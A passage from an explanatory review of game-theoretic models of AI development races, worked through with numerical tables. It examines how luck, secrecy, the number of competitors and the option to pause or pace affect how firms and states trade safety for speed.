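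Total effort depends on the hazard rate of luck, which is the chance that a competitor's luck stops at a given level if it has already reached that level. For a bell curve, this rate rises with the level of luck, which keeps the best results close together. For a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme results are much more common, the rate eventually falls, and the best result tends to be far ahead of the second best. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, adding competitors raises total effort under a bell curve and lowers it under a heavy-tailed distribution, at least when there are many competitors.

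The same calculation gives each competitor's pressure to cut safety, which is the density of near-ties divided by the chance of winning. Among $k$ equal competitors that chance is $1/k$, so the pressure is $k$ times the density, which is exactly Ryvkin and Drugov's expression for total effort under that cost. In the next table, a rival's victory is worth nothing, everyone starts at full safety, and complete safety reduces performance by one unit. The heavy-tailed luck distribution is an example from their paper, with density $1/(1+x)^2$ for luck $x$ above zero.

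| Equal competitors | Pressure with a bell curve of spread 1 | Pressure with exponential luck averaging 1 | Pressure with heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

When luck follows a bell curve, two competitors have no reason to begin cutting safety, but five do. When luck is heavy-tailed, adding competitors weakens the pressure to cut safety, because the winner's margin is usually too large for a little extra speed to have closed. Ryvkin and Drugov note that innovation tends to produce heavy tails, since a breakthrough is a rare result of many failed attempts. A crowded research race may therefore give equal competitors less reason to cut corners than a bell curve suggests. But for a leader whose own score is certain, the pressures from independent rivals still add up, however the rivals' luck is distributed.

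### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In those calculations, every new competitor has its own resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also consider what happens when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

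A simple race model shows why speed is more attractive to a firm with a smaller chance of winning. If each firm finishes at a constant hazard rate proportional to its speed, going 1 percent faster raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5 percent with two equal firms and 0.9 percent with ten. A firm can raise its chance only by reducing its rivals' chances, which total 50 percent with two firms and 90 percent with ten. This result agrees with the bell-curve column above but not with the heavy-tailed one.

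Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical level and more dangerous when it is above.

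Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the number of laboratories with a different model. If $N$ laboratories share the industry's hazard equally, adding another means that each laboratory takes into account a smaller share of its own hazard and has one more rival from which it can take the prize. Under Gan's main assumptions, laboratories never respond to an additional competitor by racing less. In his numerical cases with one to five laboratories, total risk rises with each addition. Neither model covers a race in which one competitor is much less predictable than the others, so they support concern about crowded races more than concern about dark horses.

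### When firms share the same faults

Competitors that use similar methods may share the same faults. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out that AI developers adapt many of their products from a small set of underlying models. They study two firms that can deploy a possibly unsafe technology immediately or test it first. A stronger correlation between the firms' safety risks makes it more likely that both deploy too early.

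Suppose each technology has an even chance of being safe and testing would detect any fault. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe technology and loses 1.2 from an unsafe one, so deploying without tests loses 0.1 on average. But a firm that deploys first keeps 80 percent of the market if a rival with a safe technology arrives later, instead of the half it would get if both had waited.

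The advantage of going first matters only if both technologies are safe. If their risks are independent, the chance of that is 25 percent, so going first gains 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, less than the 0.1 it loses. If their risks are perfectly correlated, the chance is 50 percent and the gain is 0.15, which exceeds the loss. Each firm then deploys immediately whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited.

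Firms might still rush when their risks are independent. If one deploys early, the other gains 0.075 by joining it, which is more than its half of the loss, 0.05. The firms might therefore both wait or both rush, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute rushing to the fear of missing out.

Correlated risks can also make firms wait too long. If testing is unreliable and the risks are perfectly correlated, one firm's launch reveals whether the other's technology is safe. Each may then prefer to let its rival go first, even when both would earn more by deploying immediately.

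Similarity therefore protects the leader in Cabral's race but can encourage haste in Choi and colleagues' market. In Cabral's race, the competitors' progress is correlated, and the leader fears failing when its rival succeeds. In the market, the technologies' faults are correlated, and a firm loses most when both it and its rival succeed, because they must then share customers. The firms in the market also start level, can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period, and pay for only part of the harm it causes. Early deployment would be less attractive to them if it could cause an irreversible disaster.

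A leader that copies a dark horse's method may also copy its faults. In the example, if the risks are perfectly correlated instead of independent, the chance that both technologies are unsafe rises from 25 to 50 percent, but the chance that at least one is unsafe falls from 75 to 50 percent. If a single unsafe technology would be a disaster for everyone, sharing a method makes disaster less likely once both firms have deployed. But if society could cope with one failure by relying on the other technology, sharing a method removes that protection.

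## Luck and secrecy in models of races with a shared disaster

The earlier calculations of a leader's best safety level held the rival's safety fixed. In a real race, the rival may cut safety when the leader does, and this can matter more than the rival's spread. Suppose a leader is 0.2 ahead of a perfectly predictable rival, on the scale where full safety sets a team back by 1, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader can keep to full safety if the rival does, but if the rival is free to drop its precautions, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

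That result comes from the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In it, each team chooses its level of safety based on what the teams know about each other, so the model can also separate the effects of secrecy from those of luck.

### What the teams know

Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins. A larger $\mu$ makes skill more important relative to cutting corners. If $\mu$ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully safe team. If $\mu$ is 4 and there are two teams, the weaker one trails by more than 1 unit of capability over half the time, and in those cases it would lose to a fully safe opponent even if it dropped every precaution.

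Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. All $n$ teams then choose the same safety level $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Each extra win is worth $es$, where $e$ is enmity, because a rival's victory would have been worth $(1-e)s$ anyway. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$ whenever the team would have won without it, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the loss balance at

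$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability, $x$. It then chooses

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{1+e(n-1)}$$

again with a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful, as the $f/F$ condition implies, because they are more likely to win.

With public information, every team knows every capability. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two most capable teams. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can match its score only by lowering its own safety to $s-\Delta$. Winning at that level is worth $s-\Delta$ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The second team therefore gives up if $s-\Delta \le (1-e)s$, which is the same as $es \le \Delta$. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition:

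$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

When enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so the second team would have to abandon all its precautions just to draw level.

The next table applies these formulas to two teams.

| $\mu$ | Enmity | Chance of disaster, no information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
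| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind. A team without this knowledge cannot tell whether cutting corners would save it from losing or spoil a race it was going to win. Armstrong and colleagues call such knowledge an information hazard because the teams would be better off without it.

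Private information is usually safer than public information when skill matters a lot. With private information, only teams of low capability take risks, so the winner is careless only if both teams are weak. With public information, the winner is careless if the teams are close in capability, which is more common. Doubling $\mu$ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter with private information but only to about half with public information. At low enmity and low $\mu$, public information is safer, because a team that learns it is behind has less reason to keep competing.

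Secrecy also changes the effect of extra teams. With private information and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33 to 67 percent if $\mu$ is 2. If $\mu$ is 10, the same change lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak.

### An uncertain gap that both sides will see

The public-information formula also covers cases where a rival's position is uncertain at first but becomes known before anyone chooses a safety level. In an invented example with an enmity of 1, the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 above or 0.5 below its average. If the gap is negative, the rival is ahead, and its safety level equals the size of its lead.

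| Average gap | Winner's safety if the gap is certain | If the gap is 0.5 larger | If the gap is 0.5 smaller | Average with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Uncertainty about the gap makes a close race safer, because either side might turn out to be well ahead, and a clear lead lets the winner be careful. When the average gap is 1, uncertainty makes the race less safe. The leader would already be fully safe at that gap, so a larger one can't add safety, while a smaller one forces the leader to cut it. At an average gap of 0.5 the two effects cancel, and at 1.5 the leader can remain fully safe even if the gap turns out to be smaller than average.

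A bell curve gives similar results. The steady rival and the dark horse from earlier have spreads of 0.1 and 0.4. If the lead averages 0.2, the winner's average safety is 0.20 against the steady rival and 0.35 against the dark horse. If the lead averages 1, the figures are 0.96 and 0.84.

When the rival's safety was fixed, the ranking at a lead of 0.2 was the opposite: the leader kept full safety against the steady rival and cut it slightly against the dark horse. A steady rival close behind is harmless if it never reacts, but if it can react it is the more dangerous of the two, because both sides know that a little corner-cutting could decide the race.

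### Luck that remains when capabilities are known

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the outcome through their logistic formula for the chance of winning, in which a higher decisiveness, $m$, means luck matters less. As $m$ grows without limit, their results approach those of the earlier model.

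Both sides' choices are easy to calculate at an enmity of 1 with public information. If $P$ is the leader's chance of winning, the condition for cutting safety gives

$$s_L = \frac{1}{m(1-P)}, \qquad s_R = \frac{1}{mP}$$

for the leader and the rival, each with a maximum of 1. Two equal competitors both choose $2/m$. The next table solves these equations together with the formula for $P$.

| Decisiveness | Chance of disaster, no lead | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 1 |
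|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 58% | 17% |
| 10 | 80% | 76% | 18% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% | 14% |
| no luck | 100% | 80% | 0% |

In a close race, luck makes both sides more careful because cutting corners improves their chances less. At a lead of 1, however, a little luck makes the race more dangerous. Without luck, the leader would be fully safe and sure to win. With a little luck, at a decisiveness of 10, the leader cuts its safety to 0.90 and still has an 11 percent chance of losing to a rival whose safety level is 0.11. The danger disappears only when luck matters enough to discourage the rival from cutting corners.

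Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all the gaps that could arise when both capabilities are drawn from the same range. They prove that, with no information or private information, the risk of disaster rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when decisiveness is extremely high than when it is close to zero. In their simulations with public information, the risk rises steeply, then falls slightly once $m$ passes 20. The risk in the column for a lead of 0.2 also falls slightly at the end.

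They also prove that having no information is never more dangerous than having private information. When $\mu$ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, their no-information formula gives a risk of about 1 percent if $m$ is 5, 11 percent if $m$ is 10, and 20 percent if luck plays no part.

Making capabilities public can make a race safer or more dangerous than keeping them private, depending on how close the competitors are. If they learn that they are far apart, both can relax, because cutting corners would achieve little. But competitors who learn that they are almost level each have a strong reason to cut safety to get ahead.

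The decisiveness $m$ determines which effect is larger. At a near-tie, a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning by about $m/4$ times the gain, so halving $m$ halves the benefit of cutting corners. Luck therefore makes races between competitors known to be equal much safer. It has less effect on secret races, because much of their danger comes from competitors that know their own capability is low, assume they are behind, and still cut corners when luck is moderate.

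In the simulation with $\mu$ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information when $m$ is below about 6, and less dangerous when $m$ is higher. At $m=6$, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time. The excess danger from public information must shrink again as luck disappears, because the formulas for a race without luck, with the same $\mu$ and enmity, give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is public or private.

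In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive, so revealing capabilities is probably beneficial early in a technology's development. They also advise readers not to rely too much on any one model, including theirs. The advice to reveal capabilities depends on the typical race being close and uncertain enough for the simulation to describe it. It doesn't follow that a leader with a comfortable lead benefits from more luck.

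### When the loser's carelessness counts

So far only the winner's safety has mattered. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Overall safety is then a weighted average, with a weight of $\gamma$ on the winner's safety and $1-\gamma$ on the loser's. When nobody knows any capability, this multiplies the safety level that both choose by

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-e)$$

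unless the maximum of 1 applies. At an enmity of 1, giving both sides equal weight halves their safety. If a competitor loses, its precautions only make its rival's victory safer, which is worth nothing to it at that level of enmity.

When information is private and enmity is somewhat below 1, weak competitors become more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this extra care is too small to offset the general decline in safety.

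A trailing rival can therefore be dangerous even if it never catches up. In the table above, at a lead of 1 and a decisiveness of 5, the trailing rival wins only 20 percent of the time but chooses a safety level of 0.25. If losers can cause disasters too, that low safety level is also dangerous in the 80 percent of cases where the rival loses.

### A choice between racing and pausing

Governments may find it easier to choose between racing and pausing than to fine-tune a safety level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant tasks. Pausing sets the safety level at 1, while racing lowers it to 0.85, which gives the winner a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

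In this model a catastrophe can be worse than defeat. Its cost, $C$, is measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1, and it can be larger than 1. The value of winning instead of losing safely is $W$, which plays the same role as enmity. Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, is simply $1/m$. If its rival pauses, the leader should pause too when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-P) - 1$$

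where $s$ is the safety level of a racing state, $e$ is the mathematical constant and $P$ is the leader's chance of winning if both pause. The trailing state's condition has $P$ in place of $1-P$.

The next table applies these conditions with $W$ at 1.

| Lead | $\sigma$ | Leader pauses if $C$ is at least | Trailing rival pauses if $C$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
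| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.9 |

A joint pause is stable only if both states want to keep to it, and the trailing state is harder to satisfy. When luck plays a larger part in the race, the trailing state has less reason to abandon the pause, because doing so gains it only 0.15 units of performance, and that gain matters less in a more random race. Roussel and colleagues therefore find that moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational.

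The leader's own condition doesn't always move in the same direction. Doubling $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the leader slightly less willing to join a pause once its lead passes about 0.11. If the rival is racing, it also makes the leader less willing to pause alone once its lead passes about 0.26. These effects are small, but they arise for the same reason as the extra danger at a lead of 1 in the previous model: a leader that was almost sure to win now has more reason to fear losing.

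Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds. Their finding is therefore about how luck affects which state wins, and a race that might have no winner would need a different calculation.

### Giving one rival its own spread

None of these models lets one competitor be less predictable than the other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, decisiveness applies to the whole race. Both capabilities come from the same range, and a larger $\mu$ raises the average capability, the typical gap and the spread together, so the model can't distinguish an unpredictable rival from a steady one with the same average. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is similarly limited because its competitors learn about safety at the same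 rate and lose the same amount in a catastrophe. As an extension, it discusses competitors that invest different amounts in safety, but not competitors that differ in predictability.

The limitation matters less for research luck than it seems to, because an erratic rival lowers the decisiveness of a two-sided race just as an erratic leader would. If the leader is predictable, a decisiveness of 20 (a combined spread of about 0.09) describes a race against a steady rival, and a decisiveness of 5 (a combined spread of about 0.36) describes a race against a dark horse.

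At a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.21 against the steady rival and 0.48 against the dark horse. At a lead of 1, it chooses 0.91 and 0.98. The leader has less reason to cut safety against the dark horse in both cases, yet at the larger lead the total chance of disaster is 17 percent with the dark horse and 14 percent with the steady rival. This is because the dark horse takes few precautions and wins 20 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the steady rival.

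A hidden position is harder to analyze because the two sides know different things, but auction theory provides a way to study it. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays its own bid. A bidder that values the item at $x$ and wins with a bid of $b$ makes a profit of $x-b$. In a race without luck at an enmity of 1, a team with capability $x$ that wins with a score of $b$ receives a payoff equal to its safety level, which is also $x-b$. The race with private information is therefore the same game as the auction, with safety in place of profit, so long as no team would want a safety level above 1.

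*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) describes a 1961 example by William Vickrey in which one bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2. The weaker bidder bids more aggressively than it would against an equal, and the stronger bidder bids less aggressively. In a race where one team's capability lies between 0 and 0.5 and the other's between 0 and 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.17 if it came from the weaker range and 0.28 if it came from the stronger one. The stronger team's capability also has a larger spread, so the example does not separate the effect of strength from the effect of spread.

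Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, solve the auction for any pair of uniform ranges, so a modeler can widen one competitor's range without changing its average. They also present Vickrey's solution for when everyone knows one bidder's value. That case fits a leader whose capability is public and a rival whose capability is secret.

Suppose the leader is ahead by $L$ on average, and the rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere within $d$ of its average. If $d$ is at most a third of $L$, the leader guards against the rival's best case and chooses a safety level of $L-d$, or 1 if that is lower. If $d$ is larger, and the limit of 1 doesn't bind, the leader picks its safety level at random between

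$$\frac{(L+d)^2}{8d} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{L+d}{2}$$

It has to be unpredictable because a strong rival that could predict its score would beat it by a hair.

| Rival's range around its average | Leader's safety at an average lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| ±0.05 | 0.15 |
| ±0.2 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| ±0.5 | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| ±1 | 0.18 to 0.60 |

The leader's safety falls when there is a little uncertainty about the rival, but can rise again when the uncertainty is large. The lower figure in each row is also the leader's expected payoff, because the leader is certain to win at that safety level. This payoff is smallest when $d$ equals $L$, so the leader does worst against a hidden rival whose best possible position just equals the leader's. When the range is wider, many of the rival's possible positions are too weak to threaten the leader.

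Auctions in which losers also pay their bids are a closer match to a race where effort is used up whether or not it succeeds. *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (2026) allows each bidder a different distribution of values and finds that neither benefits from facing a stronger opponent, meaning one at least as likely to exceed any given value. A dark horse is more likely than a steady rival to exceed high values but less likely to exceed low ones, so the result doesn't rank the two.

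The auction solution can also be used to compare a rival whose position is hidden with one whose position both sides learn before choosing their safety levels. In the next table the rival's range is ±0.5, enmity is 1 and luck plays no part.

| Average lead | Chance of disaster, rival's position certain | Uncertain, then revealed to both | Hidden from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 71% | 78% |
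| 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 43% |

At a lead of 0.2, uncertainty makes the race slightly safer even if the leader never learns the rival's position. At a lead of 1, keeping the rival's position secret is far more dangerous than letting the leader learn that the rival is close. The leader cannot tell whether it is 0.5 or 1.5 ahead, so it chooses a safety level between 0.56 and 0.75 even when the rival is hopelessly behind.

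Roussel and colleagues conjecture that greater uncertainty about the gap would make a joint pause easier to sustain. The auction calculation treats safety as a continuous choice, which is not quite the choice they study, but it gives a reason to doubt the conjecture when the lead is comfortable. It also suggests that such a leader could gain from an inspection whose results both sides see, which at an average lead of 1 would raise the leader's chance of a safe victory from 56 to 87.5 percent.

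## Pausing when the rival may be hidden or may never stop

When competitors choose their level of safety only once, each has to guess what the other will do. In a longer race, they can watch each other and adjust. A leader can slow down and see whether its rival does the same, and a trailing rival can hold out for a breakthrough before it cuts corners on safety.

### Waiting for a breakthrough

Stafford and colleagues model two states racing for a strategic advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which the other can see. In every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so a trailing state may catch up by luck. A state can deploy the technology at once or wait. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, the technology works perfectly and safely.

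Suppose the trailing state is at level 1, and the leader will reach level 3 and win safely if the trailing state waits. If the trailing state deploys now, it ends the race with probability $a$, either by winning or by causing a disaster, and the chance of disaster is $d$. A disaster costs each state 1, and losing costs $e$, its enmity. Deploying is worthwhile if

$$e\,a > d$$

With a disaster risk of 11 percent and $a$ at 0.5, the trailing state deploys if its enmity is above 0.22. If its technology is so weak that $a$ is only 0.2, that threshold rises to 0.55.

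Research luck makes a trailing state more likely to win, but it can also make that state less reckless, because it has more to gain by waiting. If waiting gives the trailing state a chance $w$ of catching up and winning safely, the condition becomes $ea(1-w) > d$. With $w$ at 0.4, the first threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.37.

Stafford and colleagues find that, under some conditions on the disaster risks and the pace of research, the product $ea$ also determines which stage of the race is most dangerous. When $ea$ is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. At intermediate values, the trailing state waits while it is behind, but the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up, because both states then deploy the weaker version. At high values, the trailing state gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful if it catches up.

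A leader that expects such a gamble may deploy early to prevent it. Suppose enmity is 0.25 and the trailing state would make the attempt from the first example. If the leader stands by, it loses 0.21 on average, counting the chances of both disaster and defeat. If it can go first with an 85 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, its average loss falls to 0.11. If each state's disasters harmed only itself, the leader would lose slightly less by standing by than by going first, so it would wait.

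Safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and the leader is one level ahead. If deploying at full power carries a disaster risk of more than 20 percent, then in the safest equilibrium, neither state deploys until the gap closes or the leader reaches level 3. The total chance of disaster is then about 4 percent. If safety research lowers the risk of a full-power deployment to 16 percent, both states deploy at full power immediately, and the total chance of disaster rises to about 17 percent. A leader that shares a partial safety improvement with its rival may therefore tempt the rival to deploy.

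### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race without research luck. Two firms start level, and each advances at the same fixed speed until it decides to stop permanently. While either is still advancing, a disaster may wipe out both firms' future profits. The hazard rate of the disaster depends on the technology of whichever firm is more advanced. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

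If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology cannot go beyond a certain ceiling. A firm that always believed its rival was about to stop would expect further progress to put it ahead, so it would overestimate the profits from continuing. The ceiling is the point where even this overestimated gain in profit, as a proportion of current profit, no longer exceeds the hazard rate. Each firm can stop there, confident that its rival will then choose to stop too.

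There is also a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the floor comes after 1.9 units of development and the ceiling after 3.5. The chance of a disaster before reaching the floor is 44 percent, and before reaching the ceiling it is 78 percent. Firms that see each other's decisions are guaranteed to stop, but they may stop far too late.

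A firm may also learn only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground while the other keeps creating danger. *Racing to Ruin* illustrates the stakes with another example, in which racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster each year. For each firm, the outcome is worth 10 years of current profit if both stop, 1.2 years if both race forever, and 0.7 years if it stops while its rival races forever.

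The firms would gain a lot by stopping together, but racing forever is still an equilibrium in this example if a stop takes more than 15 years on average to become visible. If the hazard rate doubles, the delay must exceed 35 years, so a more dangerous technology makes it easier for the firms to stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes, by contrast, that a worse disaster gives the leader no more reason to stop if the rival will deploy anyway. Suppose deployment by either side causes a disaster with probability $q$ and a loss of $D$ to each side, and winning without a disaster is worth 1. The leader expects $(1-q)-qD$ from deploying first and $-qD$ from letting the rival go first. The difference is $1-q$, which doesn't depend on $D$. The two papers differ on whether the rival would stop if the leader did. If it would, the leader can avoid the disaster by stopping,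 so a worse disaster is a stronger reason to stop.

### How much trust stopping requires

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm may face a rival that will never stop. Trust is the probability that the rival is instead a rational firm that might stop. They express trust as odds, which the table below converts to probabilities.

Two rational firms can stop together at a date both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. The next table uses the same example for firms whose trust is 8.3 percent.

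| Average delay before a stop becomes visible | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What can happen at a trust of 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 7.3% | 26% | stopping immediately or racing forever |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% | only racing forever |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | only racing forever |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | one may stop first and the other follow |

Low levels of trust are enough here because racing forever is so much worse than stopping together. When stopping together requires less trust than stopping first, as in the first two rows, there are three zones:

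- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, rational firms may stop together immediately, but they may also race forever, since neither will stop first.
- With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise be likely to keep racing. This limits how often two rational firms can race forever.

Faster detection makes it harder for the firms to stop together because it makes waiting for proof more attractive. A firm that keeps racing until it sees that its rival has stopped won't be left behind by a rival that never stops. If the rival has stopped, waiting is worth 5.5 years of profit when detection takes two years and 8.1 when it takes six months, compared with 10 if both firms stop at the same time. As detection gets faster, both firms come to prefer waiting, so neither stops.

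A shorter delay also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. Stopping first against such a rival is worth 3.2 years of profit with a two-year delay and 6.3 years with a six-month delay. At a trust of 8.3 percent, stopping early is no longer an equilibrium once the average delay falls below about 28 months, but it can be one again below about seven months.

The recovery is weak at this level of trust. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most the square of the odds needed to stop first divided by the actual odds. That limit is 90 percent with a six-month detection delay and 30 percent even with instant detection.

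Unlike a dark horse, a rival that may never stop makes perfectly predictable technical progress, and only its intentions are in doubt. Doubt about whether it would ever stop gives each firm more reason to continue, whereas in the earlier example, doubt about whether the rival was really racing gave the leader more time to test.

### Slowing down until safety catches up

A permanent stop is drastic, and neither firm in *Racing to Ruin* begins with a lead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume as often as they like. The paper responds to calls in 2026 to pace AI development so that safety research can keep up.

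Each firm chooses how fast to advance its technology, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold marks the most advanced technology that safety research can handle, and it rises at a steady rate that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and a pause doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

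Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are both at the threshold move up with it. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader does whatever is best for it given that the follower is racing.

In an invented example, the threshold rises at half a firm's full speed. At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 percent. Both firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, and the hazard rate is constant above the threshold. The payoffs below are in years of current profit and assume that both firms start at the threshold.

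| Hazard rate above the threshold, per year | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 | 11.1 | racing only |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | racing and pacing |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | pacing only |

The boundaries between the three ranges are 5 and 10 percent. If $g$ is the threshold's speed as a fraction of full speed, $\alpha$ is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profit and $\beta$ is the rate at which it lowers its rival's, the boundaries are

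$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha$$

The lower boundary is the growth in profit that both firms give up by pacing together, and the upper boundary is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. When the hazard is between these boundaries, pacing together is worthwhile but slowing down alone is not, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh show that a threat to race forever after any breach sustains pacing only when pacing together is at least as good as racing together, so the threat doesn't reduce the lower boundary. If the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, the same boundaries apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

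While the follower races, a leader that is willing to let it catch up acts according to its own distance from the threshold:

- Below the threshold, the leader races until it gets there.
- At the threshold, it moves up at the threshold's speed while the follower closes the gap.
- A little above the threshold, it pauses completely until either the threshold or the follower catches up.
- Far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting would take too long and the technology it already has would stay dangerous meanwhile.

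If the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, the leader may also race a little further before it pauses. In the example with a constant hazard of 8 percent, two level firms prefer pausing to racing only if they are less than about 1.1 years of full-speed development above the threshold. By the time a leader decides that the danger justifies a pause, the leader may be too far above the threshold for a pause to be worthwhile.

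### When a lead makes slowing down harder

Whether the leader should let its rival catch up depends on what the rival will do once they are level. If the leader is at the threshold and the hazard is 8 percent, racing throughout is worth 7.7 years of current profit. The next table shows what the leader gets if it slows to the threshold's speed instead, and how likely the rival must be to start pacing for slowing to be the better choice.

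| Lead (years of full-speed development) | Years until the rival catches up | Payoff if the rival then paces | Payoff if the rival then races | Chance of pacing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 1 | 2 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 16% |
| 3 | 6 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 7.4 | 6.9 | even certainty is not enough |

A leader with a larger lead needs to trust its rival more before slowing down. In races for a single prize, by contrast, a large lead lets the leader be careful. In this model the leader profits from being ahead throughout the race, and slowing down uses up its lead gradually. Slowing down benefits the leader only when the two are level and start pacing together, which takes longer if the gap is wide.

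At a hazard of 12 percent, a leader that is one year ahead should slow down even if the rival is certain to race after catching up. The leader gets 6.1 from slowing down and 5.9 from racing, because the two safe years are worth more than the lead. At 4 percent, the leader should race whatever the rival intends. The possibility that the rival may never slow down changes the leader's decision only when the hazard is between the two boundaries.

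In Fudenberg and Koh's own example in the middle range, a leader with a small lead gets 0.3396 from slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing, and 0.3448 from racing throughout. The difference is only 1.5 percent, so such a leader would lose little by testing its rival's intentions.

### Progress that stays hidden until release

AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* represents this with a deployment lag, the time between developing a capability and releasing it. During the lag, the new capability stays hidden and produces neither profit nor danger.

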